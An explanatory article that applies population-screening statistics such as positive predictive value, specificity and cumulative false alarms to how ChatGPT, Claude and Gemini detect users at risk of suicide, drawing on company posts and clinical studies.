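# Population Screening Theory and Crisis Detection in AI Chatbots

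## How chatbots look for users in crisis, and why this is screening

Crisis detection in AI chatbots is the automated search of conversations for signs that a user is at risk of suicide or serious self-harm. A system that finds such signs may show a helpline number, change how the chatbot replies, pass the conversation to a human reviewer, or notify a parent or friend. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all do some version of this. Medicine has long done something similar, called screening, which checks a large and mostly healthy population to find the few people who need further assessment. The theory of when screening helps, and when it does more harm than good, applies to chatbots fairly well, though not perfectly.

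Here, a crisis means that a user is at risk of suicide or serious self-harm. A flag is a system's judgement that a message, conversation or user shows signs of a crisis.

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion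 weekly users, as Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* notes. Assuming, only for illustration, that the share stayed the same, the count would now be about 1.5 million.

These estimates are based on what people write, so they don't measure how many are in danger. The 1.2 million excludes people at serious risk who never mention it to ChatGPT, and it may include some who were at little risk that week. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

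### The detection chain

The chatbot's own model makes the first check for signs of crisis. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. It also trains them to direct users who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or an international directory elsewhere. The model both recognises the risk and responds to it in its reply, without a separate alarm. OpenAI conceded that in a long conversation, a model might correctly offer a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards.

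A separate classifier can run alongside the chatbot. Anthropic describes the one on Claude.ai as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. It flags possible suicidal ideation and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic's published protocol also includes users who want advice on helping somebody else in distress. The target is deliberately wider than users in crisis. Flagging a novelist would be a false alarm in a test for crisis, but it is a correct result when the aim is to find anyone who might want to see a helpline number. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies that violate its models' safety training. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that some replies had not been blocked because the classifier underrated their severity, and it was adjusting the thresholds, the scores above which the system acts.

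On Claude, a flag triggers a banner. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from the separate detection system, not from Claude, and that if users dismiss it, it does not reappear for about two hours. The banner directs users to helplines from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a worldwide directory of them, and to a five-minute safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. Using or ignoring these resources does not affect the user's account. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss a chance to help, a preference that is easier to defend for a banner than it would be for a phone call to a relative.

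OpenAI also has a response that involves no outside help. It moves sensitive conversations to a safer model, which writes the next reply.

Bringing in another person is a much bigger step, and for adults it is recent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests opening lines so the user can reach out first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason and a link to guidance on difficult conversations,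 but no transcript.

The one-hour review time is only a target, and staffing may be a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This is a reason to want the actual times for Trusted Contact reviews, though it does not show how quickly they run.

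For teenagers, the contact is a parent, who can link their account to the teen's and receive notices when there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) extended these notices to eating disorders. With that launch, OpenAI also put users in the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

Contacting the police is the last step in escalation, and companies mostly do not take it. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported an exception for teens. If OpenAI's staff judge a child to be in danger and cannot reach the parents, they might contact the police. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on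 AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support, rather than just recommending outside help. Their survey of company policies dates from February 2026, before Trusted Contact was introduced.

*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two responses in Google's Gemini. Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel when a user may need mental health information, and a one-touch link to a crisis hotline when the conversation points to suicide or self-harm. The link stays for the rest of the conversation. This looks like a change in policy, because two months earlier Saltz and Leibowicz had recorded that Gemini redirected high-probability cases to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They doubt that a chatbot gives adequate support by clinical standards if it ends the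 conversation and displays a phone number.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model itself, plus automated monitoring | The model itself, plus a separate classifier | Recognition of two levels of need |
| What the user sees | Helpline details; sometimes a reply from a different model | Supportive reply and a dismissible banner with helplines and a safety plan | Help panel, or a hotline link that stays in view |
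| Human review of self-harm flags | Yes, before any notice to a Trusted Contact | None described for automated flags; separate procedures for reports from outside | None described |
| Who else may hear | A Trusted Contact, if the adult user chose one; a linked parent | Helplines and Koko receive no conversations | Nobody, in the published description |

All three companies direct users to helplines, but only OpenAI describes a way to alert someone the user knows after a flag.

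### What makes this screening

Screening means testing people who have not asked to be tested, to find the few who need further assessment. Examples include the heel-prick test for newborns and mammograms for women with no symptoms. A positive result calls for that further assessment but does not establish that the person is ill.

Diagnosis is a closer look at one person, and it draws on much more than a single test. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, a clinician assessing suicide risk weighs what the patient says, recent events, access to means and past behaviour, often with a structured interview such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Earlier attempts and self-injury are the most reliable indicators, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Even clinicians who have it cannot predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide. A chatbot's flag rests on less evidence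 than a diagnosis, so it should carry less weight.

Screening also differs from answering a request. A user who asks for a crisis line and gets the number has received a service, and no one had to guess whether they were in crisis. The system does have to guess about everyone else whose messages pass through it, including people drafting a cover letter or checking a recipe. Users who tell the chatbot that they want to die fall between these two groups. They should clearly get a caring answer, but they have not asked for an assessment, much less for a relative to be told.

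The analogy with medical screening is loose in several ways, including timing. Clinics test patients every few months or years, whereas chatbot companies test users continuously. Neither schedule suits suicidal risk perfectly. People can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, so a negative result from the morning may be of little use by evening, but continuous testing creates more opportunities for error.

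Consent is also weaker than in conventional screening. A woman invited for a mammogram can decline, but detection comes with the chatbot, and few people sign up to have their messages checked for suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact is a partial exception because the adult user has to switch it on and can remove the contact at any time, which makes it closer to a monitoring programme in which a patient enrols.

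Unlike a mammogram, which has no effect on whether there is a tumour, a chatbot can affect the condition it screens for. Its reply may calm a user or make things worse, and either way it shapes the next message the classifier reads. A chatbot can also ask a follow-up question on the spot. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots might serve as "gatekeepers", the term in suicide prevention for ordinary people trained to ask about suicidal thoughts and guide someone to help. But the exchange also lets users learn what sets off the safeguards. The primer cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who told a chatbot that he was not suicidal at a time when he was.

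So the effect of the test is harder to separate from the effect of the treatment than it is in medicine, but the calculations of hits and errors still apply.

### The two-by-two table

This example uses illustrative numbers. Of 1,000 users, 50 are in crisis, and a system flags 135 of the 1,000. The share in crisis is set far above anything OpenAI reports so that the counts are whole numbers.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
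|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed crises) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of those tested who are truly in crisis: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true crises that the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of users not in crisis whom the system correctly leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%.
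- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true crises: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom the system catches, while PPV is the share of its flags that are right. This system catches four crises in five, yet seven in ten of its flags are wrong. Engineers call these measures recall and precision, and OpenAI uses those words in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a rare disease. The same test has a lower PPV when the condition is rarer.

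Every cell also depends on the reference standard, the judgement or outcome used to decide who was really in crisis. This can be a clinician's interview, an expert's reading of the transcript, or a later suicide attempt. The same flags produce a different table under a different standard.

Human review works as a second test on the people the software flagged. Suppose reviewers dismiss 80 of the 95 false alarms but also mistakenly dismiss 4 of the 40 true crises. Then 51 cases go forward, 36 of them real. PPV rises from about 30% to about 71%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. The 10 crises the software missed stay missed, because reviewers see only flagged cases.

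Some published percentages can be mistaken for these measures. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to professional resources 9% of the time. The figure seems to come from a test in which the new GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, and warned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The test also graded each reply as a whole, not just on whether it included a referral.

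Anthropic's results need similar care. Its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single test messages that showed clear risk, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. These figures measure how the models answered artificial messages, so although they resemble sensitivity and specificity, they don't describe the classifier that triggers the banner. The post gives no equivalent figures for that classifier. In longer test conversations, the share of appropriate responses dropped to 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5.

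### Messages, conversations and users

The table above counts people, but a system can also judge messages or whole conversations, and the choice of unit changes the results. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate refers to users over a week, while its 0.05% estimate refers to messages. A user needs only one such conversation to count for the whole week, so we would expect the share of users to be higher. The estimates also use different definitions. The one for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and ideation. Because both the units and the definitions differ, the ratio of the two estimates isn't useful.

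Error rates also depend on the unit, so a specificity quoted without its unit is nearly meaningless. If, again for illustration, a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 200 harmless messages in a week would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors fall at random. Real errors probably cluster. A crime writer may set off the classifier every evening while most people never do. In that case, fewer users would have a false alarm, but the same users would have them repeatedly.

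Some crises are detectable only when several messages are considered together. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after an earlier message about wanting to die, possibly in another conversation on another day. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases, its context updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% across separate conversations on the default model of the time. The company gave no starting rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is decent, but a mistake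 in a summary can affect later conversations, while a mistake about a single message may not.

The unit matters most when the response is an alert to a parent. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts, each with a linked parent, and no alerts came. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute concluded that the system responds to accumulated history rather than to how severe a teen's words are. OpenAI disputed the test in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report, saying that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked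 long enough and still produced no timely alert.

A dozen or so test accounts are too few to show how the system works. If the institute's reading is correct, OpenAI is screening for a pattern in the account, and a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis would not yet have a pattern to detect.

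## What a flag means when crises are rare

A flag on a general-purpose chatbot is more likely to be a false alarm than a true crisis, even if the system judges 99% of users correctly, because so few users are in crisis. Wrongly flagging a small share of the hundreds of millions of users who are not in crisis produces more flags than correctly flagging nearly all of the million or so who are.

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) measured a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% for a crisis filter built by the health company Verily. Suppose that this filter screened ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and that 0.15% of them were in crisis, which is the share OpenAI reported in 2025 as showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is only an illustration, because it applies one company's filter to another company's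 users, takes 0.15% as the true share in crisis, and assumes that error rates for single messages hold for a person's whole week.

| Millions of users | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.19 | 6.39 | 7.58 |
| Not flagged | 0.01 | 792.41 | 792.42 |
| Total | 1.20 | 798.80 | 800.00 |

Of the 7.58 million people flagged, 1.19 million are in crisis, so the PPV is about 16%, and roughly five flags in six are false alarms. A flag is still informative because it raises the chance that a user is in crisis from 1 in 667 to about 1 in 6. For a user with no flag, the chance falls to about 1 in 66,000.

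ChatGPT has more users now, which means more true and false flags, but the positive predictive value stays the same because it depends only on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity.

The general formula comes from the same count. Let N be the number of users, p the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. There are N × p users in crisis, and the filter flags a share s of them, which makes N × p × s true flags. The other N × (1 − p) users are not in crisis, and the filter wrongly flags a share 1 − c of them, which makes N × (1 − p) × (1 − c) false alarms. PPV is true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

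PPV = p × s ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is often easier to use with odds. Dividing the true flags by the false alarms, instead of by all flags, gives:

Odds of crisis after a flag = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [s ÷ (1 − c)]

The first factor is the odds before any test. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a positive result in someone who has the condition divided by the probability in someone who does not (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). For the Verily filter this ratio is 0.990 ÷ 0.008, or about 124. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 666 by 124 gives 124 to 666, or about 1 to 5.4, which is the same 16%.

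The odds form makes it easy to change one input at a time. For messages, OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% is odds of 1 to 1,999. Multiplying by 124 gives odds of 124 to 1,999, or a PPV of about 6%.

A second test multiplies the odds again, provided the two tests make their mistakes independently. Reviewers who kept nine in ten true crises and dismissed 80 of every 95 false alarms, as in the earlier illustration of human review, would have a likelihood ratio of 5.7 and raise the PPV in the user example from 16% to about 51%. But their mistakes are probably not independent of the software's, because they read the same words that misled it. At one minute per case, 7.58 million flags a week would also occupy more than 3,000 full-time reviewers, so a small team like OpenAI's can only review flags from a much stricter filter or a much smaller group of users.

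OpenAI compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company estimates that signs of crisis are more common, appearing in 15 of every 10,000 users and 5 of every 10,000 messages. A test that correctly classified 99.9% of cases and 99.9% of non-cases would have a PPV of 9% for the disease, 33% for messages and 60% for users.

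### How specific a filter would have to be

Better sensitivity would barely change the PPV in the example. If the Verily filter caught every crisis, the PPV would still be about 16%. Halving the false alarm rate from 0.8% to 0.4% would raise it to 27%.

At a PPV of 50%, there are as many true flags as false alarms. Setting p × s equal to (1 − p) × (1 − c) and solving for c gives a required specificity of about 99.85% for users and 99.95% for messages. When sensitivity is high, a PPV of at least 50% requires a false alarm rate roughly no higher than the prevalence. A PPV of 90% allows only one-ninth as many false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 99.98% for users and 99.99% for messages.

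A small difference in specificity can mean a large difference in false alarms. A specificity of 99.2% means 8 false alarms per 1,000 people who are not in crisis, while 99.85% means 1.5. A company that reports "over 99% specificity" has therefore told us very little about how many of its flags are right.

### The Verily study

The 99.2% comes from a test with 1,800 short messages, all written by language models. Half were crisis messages, 100 in each of nine categories: suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. "Crisis" here is much broader than risk of suicide or serious self-harm. The other 900 were routine health messages on topics such as appointments, insurance, lab results, diet and prescriptions.

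Two clinicians labelled every message as crisis or non-crisis and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement). Such agreement is rare in psychiatry and suggests that few of the messages were ambiguous. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly. Verily employed both clinicians and eight of the nine authors, and it paid for the study.

The filter is a large language model with detailed clinical instructions. It missed 9 of the 900 crises and raised 7 false alarms. It was less accurate at identifying the kind of crisis. For suicide, its sensitivity was 94.4%, and it wrongly applied that label to 17 messages. At least 10 of those were crises of another kind, so anyone who followed up on them would still have found a person in crisis.

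Nelson and colleagues then tried the filter on 794 messages from a public dataset that the chip company NVIDIA uses for content safety, selected for their focus on suicide and self-harm. Clinicians checked these labels too and changed 55 of them, about 7%. These messages were longer, averaging 71 words compared with 18 in the earlier set. The researchers describe them as human data but also say that no message in the study came from a real user.

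For comparison, they ran two general-purpose filters on both sets: OpenAI's moderation model, which may not be the model that monitors ChatGPT, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. They also projected each filter's PPV at four levels of prevalence. The last column shows the PPV given by the same formula at 0.15% prevalence.

| Filter | Test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 5% | PPV at 2% | PPV at 1% | PPV at 0.5% | PPV at 0.15% |
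|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's | 99.0% | 99.2% | 87% | 72% | 56% | 38% | 16% |
| OpenAI | Verily's | 41.9% | 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 81% | 68% | 39% |
| NVIDIA | Verily's | 75.9% | 75.6% | 14% | 6% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's | 98.2% | 85.9% | 27% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's | 88.2% | 89.9% | 32% | 15% | 8% | 4% | 1.3% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's | 90.7% | 88.6% | 30% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 1.2% |

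OpenAI's filter has the best PPV on Verily's messages because it raised only one false alarm in 900. It also missed 523 of the 900 crises, so a high PPV alone doesn't show that a filter is good. It missed so many partly because it was not designed to find some types of crisis, such as neglect. It flagged 68% of the messages about suicide but only 10% of those about neglect. NVIDIA's filter had an advantage because its training data included some of the NVIDIA messages in the test.

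Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms when prevalence is low, so people need to judge the alerts. The lowest prevalence they assume, 0.5%, is still more than three times OpenAI's estimate for users and ten times its estimate for messages.

### Why the same filter did worse on other messages

On NVIDIA's messages, the Verily filter wrongly flagged 56 of 397 non-crisis messages, or 14.1%, compared with 0.8% on Verily's own messages. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the higher rate lowers the PPV to about 1%. Among 800 million users, the filter would produce 1.2 million true flags and about 113 million false alarms.

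Clinical researchers call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that many conditions lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, and that tests make most of their mistakes near the cut-off. A test set with few borderline cases will make any test look good. For example, a pregnancy test would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where the women are either definitely pregnant or very likely not, than in the wider community, where some are only just pregnant.

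Their main worked example resembles what happened with the Verily filter. In one hypothetical study, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, a positive result would then be right 78% of the time. A second study tests a cross-section of the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so a positive result would be right only 50% of the time. The orthopaedic patients in the first study were easy to tell apart from the infected ones, just as a question about an insurance claim is easy to tell apart from a suicidal message.

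The PPV formula corrects for a change in prevalence but not for a change in how hard the cases are, so neither 99.2% nor 85.9% can be applied directly to ChatGPT.

The 99.2% figure could be too high or too low. In one of the simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, specificity rises as a condition becomes rarer, because more of the population is far from the cut-off. Most messages to a general-purpose chatbot are even further from a crisis than a question about lab results. A filter might almost never flag requests for code or recipes, so its specificity across all users could be well above 99.2%.

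The PPV then depends largely on how many people write about suicide or self-harm without being in crisis, such as students with an essay on the subject, bereaved relatives, or people worried about a friend. If the Verily filter made no mistakes about anyone else but wrongly flagged 14.1% of this group, its PPV would fall below 50% once the group exceeded about 1% of all users, or seven such people for each one in crisis. OpenAI could measure this share from its own traffic, and the result would be more useful than another accuracy figure from a test set.

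### What a small test set can establish

Even if its messages are perfectly realistic, a small test leaves the PPV very uncertain. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested the detector of Sona, a mental health chatbot, on dialogues that clinicians had labelled. The detector flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 comparison dialogues, a specificity of 99.4%.

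The 95% confidence interval for specificity, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that count, runs from 97.7% to 99.8%. At a prevalence of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 100%, even this narrow range means the PPV could be anywhere from about 6% to about 43%, with 19% as the best estimate. With 800 million users, the lowest PPV would mean 18 million false alarms a week, and the highest would mean 1.6 million.

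The interval is wide because the estimate is based on two mistakes. One more or one fewer would have changed the estimated false alarm rate by half. Verily's larger test, with 7 mistakes in 900, gives a somewhat more precise estimate. Its interval for specificity is 98.4% to 99.6%, which corresponds to a PPV between about 8% and 27% in the user example.

If a filter makes no mistakes on n cases, its true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.15% would therefore take about 2,000 non-crisis cases with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.05%, the limit relevant to messages, would take about 6,000. Any false alarm would raise the number of cases needed.

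Test sets of that size are uncommon because clinicians have to label them. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), which Glasner and colleagues cite for their test dialogues, has 600 evaluation examples labelled by clinicians. They cover seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence and child abuse. The training set has about 4,000 examples, labelled by a vote among language models.

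A random sample of ordinary traffic would be realistic, but it would contain few crises. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, the sample would need about 67,000 users to include 100 of them. Researchers therefore collect crises separately and choose a comparison group, and that choice can introduce spectrum effects. Glasner and colleagues used a "strict-negative" group, which excluded dialogues with lesser warning signs as well as those with a confirmed crisis. Their confidence interval accounts for sampling error within that group but not for the borderline conversations left out of it, so the specificity in real use could be lower than 97.7%.

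### False alarms over a year

All of these figures describe one round of testing, but a chatbot tests its users again and again. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in one round for someone who is not in crisis. The chance of getting through one round without a false alarm is 1 − f. If the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, so:

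Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the weekly false-alarm rate is 0.8% and each week is independent, 8% of users who are never in crisis would have had at least one false alarm after ten weeks, and 34% after a year.

The same formula shows how favorable the main example's assumptions are. Nelson and colleagues measured their 0.8% false-positive rate on single messages. If that rate applied to each message separately, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and the PPV for users would be under 0.5%.

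In practice, though, false alarms tend to cluster in the same people. For illustration, suppose that 2% of users have a 30% chance of a false alarm each week and the other 98% have a 0.2% chance. The average is still 0.8%, but after a year only about 12% of users have had a false alarm, compared with 34% if everyone had the same 0.8% chance. Nearly everyone in the small group has one early in the year, and their later false alarms don't increase the number of users affected.

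Clustering changes who receives the false alarms without reducing the total. With 800 million users, there would be about 330 million false alarms a year in either case. If they were independent, they would reach about 270 million people, most of whom would receive one or two. If they were clustered, they would reach about 93 million people, and the 16 million in the small group would average 16 each.

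Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analysed nearly 3 million breast-screening examinations of about 900,000 American women in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. With annual digital mammograms, 8.2% of examinations led to a false-positive recall, and an estimated 56.3% of women would have at least one over ten years. The independence formula gives 57.5%, close to that estimate.

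Yet the risk varied a lot between women. Ho and colleagues estimated that with newer, three-dimensional mammograms, 31% of women in their forties with almost entirely fatty breasts would have a false-positive recall within ten years, against 67% of those with extremely dense breasts. In an equal mix of the two groups, this difference would make the overall figure over ten rounds only about three percentage points lower than if false positives were independent from round to round.

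*Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* contains a more direct measurement. Combining the false-positive rates from ten screening visits as if they were independent gives a 18.2% risk of at least one false positive. Counting only each woman's first false positive gives 15.9%, about an eighth lower, because false positives cluster in the same women. The ten-visit risk was 45.2% among women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% among the rest.

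Clustering is probably stronger in chatbots than in mammography. At each visit, a woman in her forties with extremely dense breasts has roughly three times the false recall risk of a woman the same age with almost entirely fatty breasts. A person who writes horror fiction could have hundreds of times the false alarm risk of someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets. Memory may add to the clustering, because Sona's classifier has access to its earlier decisions about a user and summaries of up to five past conversations. Glasner and colleagues did not let this history trigger an alert by itself, but a past mistake could still lead the classifier to flag a doubtful case. The 34% is therefore an upper limit for a weekly false alarm rate of 0.8%, and the true figure depends on how unevenly false alarms are spread across users.

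### Are crises easier to detect than diseases?

A reasonable objection to the comparison with rare diseases is that a user in crisis may simply write that they want to die, whereas a radiologist has to infer a tumour from a shadow. If the target is an explicit statement, a modern language model should be able to recognise it almost every time, and specificity could be far higher than medical tests achieve.

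OpenAI's estimate supports the objection. A system with a 0.8% false alarm rate would flag about 0.95% of users each week, more than six times the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's method must have been more specific than the Verily filter, or the company must have corrected for false alarms afterwards. OpenAI's moderation model raised one false alarm in 900 routine messages, so a specificity near 99.9% is possible on easy material.

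Different models also agree fairly well about what counts as a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade mental health conversations, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed about whether a crisis was present on only 204 of 3,000 items. They agreed much less about how well the chatbot had responded.

But that is still a disagreement rate of 6.8%. Claude flagged a crisis in 16.2% of the items and GPT-5 in 10.7%. These rates are 5.5 percentage points apart, so at least one of the models must have been wrong on at least 2.7% of the items. The items contained far more crises than ordinary traffic does, so this error rate wouldn't carry over directly. It does suggest that recognising a crisis is harder than spotting a few explicit words.

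Words that suggest a crisis can also mean other things. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared a language model's labels for social media posts with human judgements. For the broad category of mental health problems, the model's false positives often came from awareness campaigns, jokes, metaphors and talk about other people. For the narrower category of suicidal ideation, the model's main problem was missing short, indirect or context-dependent posts that human readers took to be about the writer.

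The objection is therefore partly right. A system that looks only for explicit, first-person statements can avoid most false alarms, and its PPV might well exceed 50%. But it would miss people who only hint at a crisis. Even when the system reads a statement correctly, the writer may not be in danger, so the PPV for actual risk could be much lower than the PPV for explicit words.

A second objection is that prevalence is higher in apps built for mental health. This is true, and it raises the PPV considerably. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on a random sample of 600 conversations with one such app, Ash. Suicidal ideation or self-injury appeared in 1.0% of them, and the detector's PPV was 54.5%, though this is based on only 11 flags. Its specificity was 99.2%, the same as Verily's. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the same detector would have a PPV of about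 15%.

A general-purpose chatbot could gain some of this advantage by first selecting conversations about emotional distress and running the crisis filter only on those. If 5% of the people in that group were in crisis, the Verily filter's PPV would be 87% with the specificity measured on routine health messages, but 27% with the specificity measured on NVIDIA's data. The lower figure is the better guide, because the first step would already have removed the routine questions that made the health-message test easy.

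## What counts as a crisis, and which crises are missed

Calculating a PPV assumes that someone can say who is really in crisis. That depends on what the system is meant to find, and "crisis" can stand for at least four different targets:

- A statement about suicide: the user has written about suicide or self-harm.
- Suicidal thoughts: the user is thinking about suicide, whether or not they have written about it.
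- Acute risk: the user may act on such thoughts within hours or days.
- A later attempt or death: an event within a stated period, such as the next year.

### One flag, four targets

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has thought about suicide most weeks since his divorce, has no plan to act, and will see his therapist tomorrow. The system flags the conversation.

| Target | What would settle the matter | Is the flag right? |
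|---|---|---|
| Statement about suicide | Reading the transcript | Yes |
| Suicidal thoughts | Asking him | Yes |
| Acute risk | A clinical assessment that day | Probably not |
| Attempt or death within a year | Waiting a year | Almost certainly not |

OpenAI's 0.15% and the labels in Verily's test both concern what people say. Some researchers separate general suicide risk from imminent risk. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* does this with chats from Sahar, an online crisis service whose trained volunteers label each conversation. Three clinical psychologists checked 600 of the chats, 200 each with no suicidal content, general risk and imminent risk. Even here, "imminent" is a reader's judgement of the chat, so a prediction counts as correct if it matches that judgement, whether or not an attempt followed.

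PPV falls steeply when the target changes from explicit statements about suicide to death by suicide. Imagine a system that flags exactly the 1.2 million weekly users whose conversations, by OpenAI's estimate, contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. If the target is explicit statements, its PPV is 100%. Now suppose that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the worldwide rate. With 800 million users, that is 80,000 deaths a year, or about 1,540 a week. Even if the system flagged every one of those people in the last week of their lives, only about 1 in 780 flagged users would die within the week, a PPV of 0.13%. Assuming 20 attempts per death, the PPV for an attempt within the week would be at most 2.6%.

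The flags are the same in all three cases. As long as the system flags everyone who writes about planning or intent, better software cannot raise the PPV for death above this limit, because far more people write about suicide than die by it.

### Predicting suicidal behaviour

A system could beat that limit only by identifying the few people who will act among all those who write about suicide. Researchers have tried to do this for more than half a century, usually with much more information than a chat transcript contains.

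*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Each study measured possible risk factors, such as depression or an earlier attempt, and then followed people to see who later had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide. The factors predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years. Few of the studies combined several factors or looked at the days and weeks after measurement, so they provide little evidence about whether a better method could work over a short period.

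Computer models do combine many factors. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies with 64 such models and more than 14 million people in five countries. Most of the models ranked people well, with an AUC of at least 0.80. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Yet for deaths, most had a PPV of 1% or less. A model that ranks people well can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags because the outcome is rare, which is also why an accurate crisis filter produces mostly false alarms.

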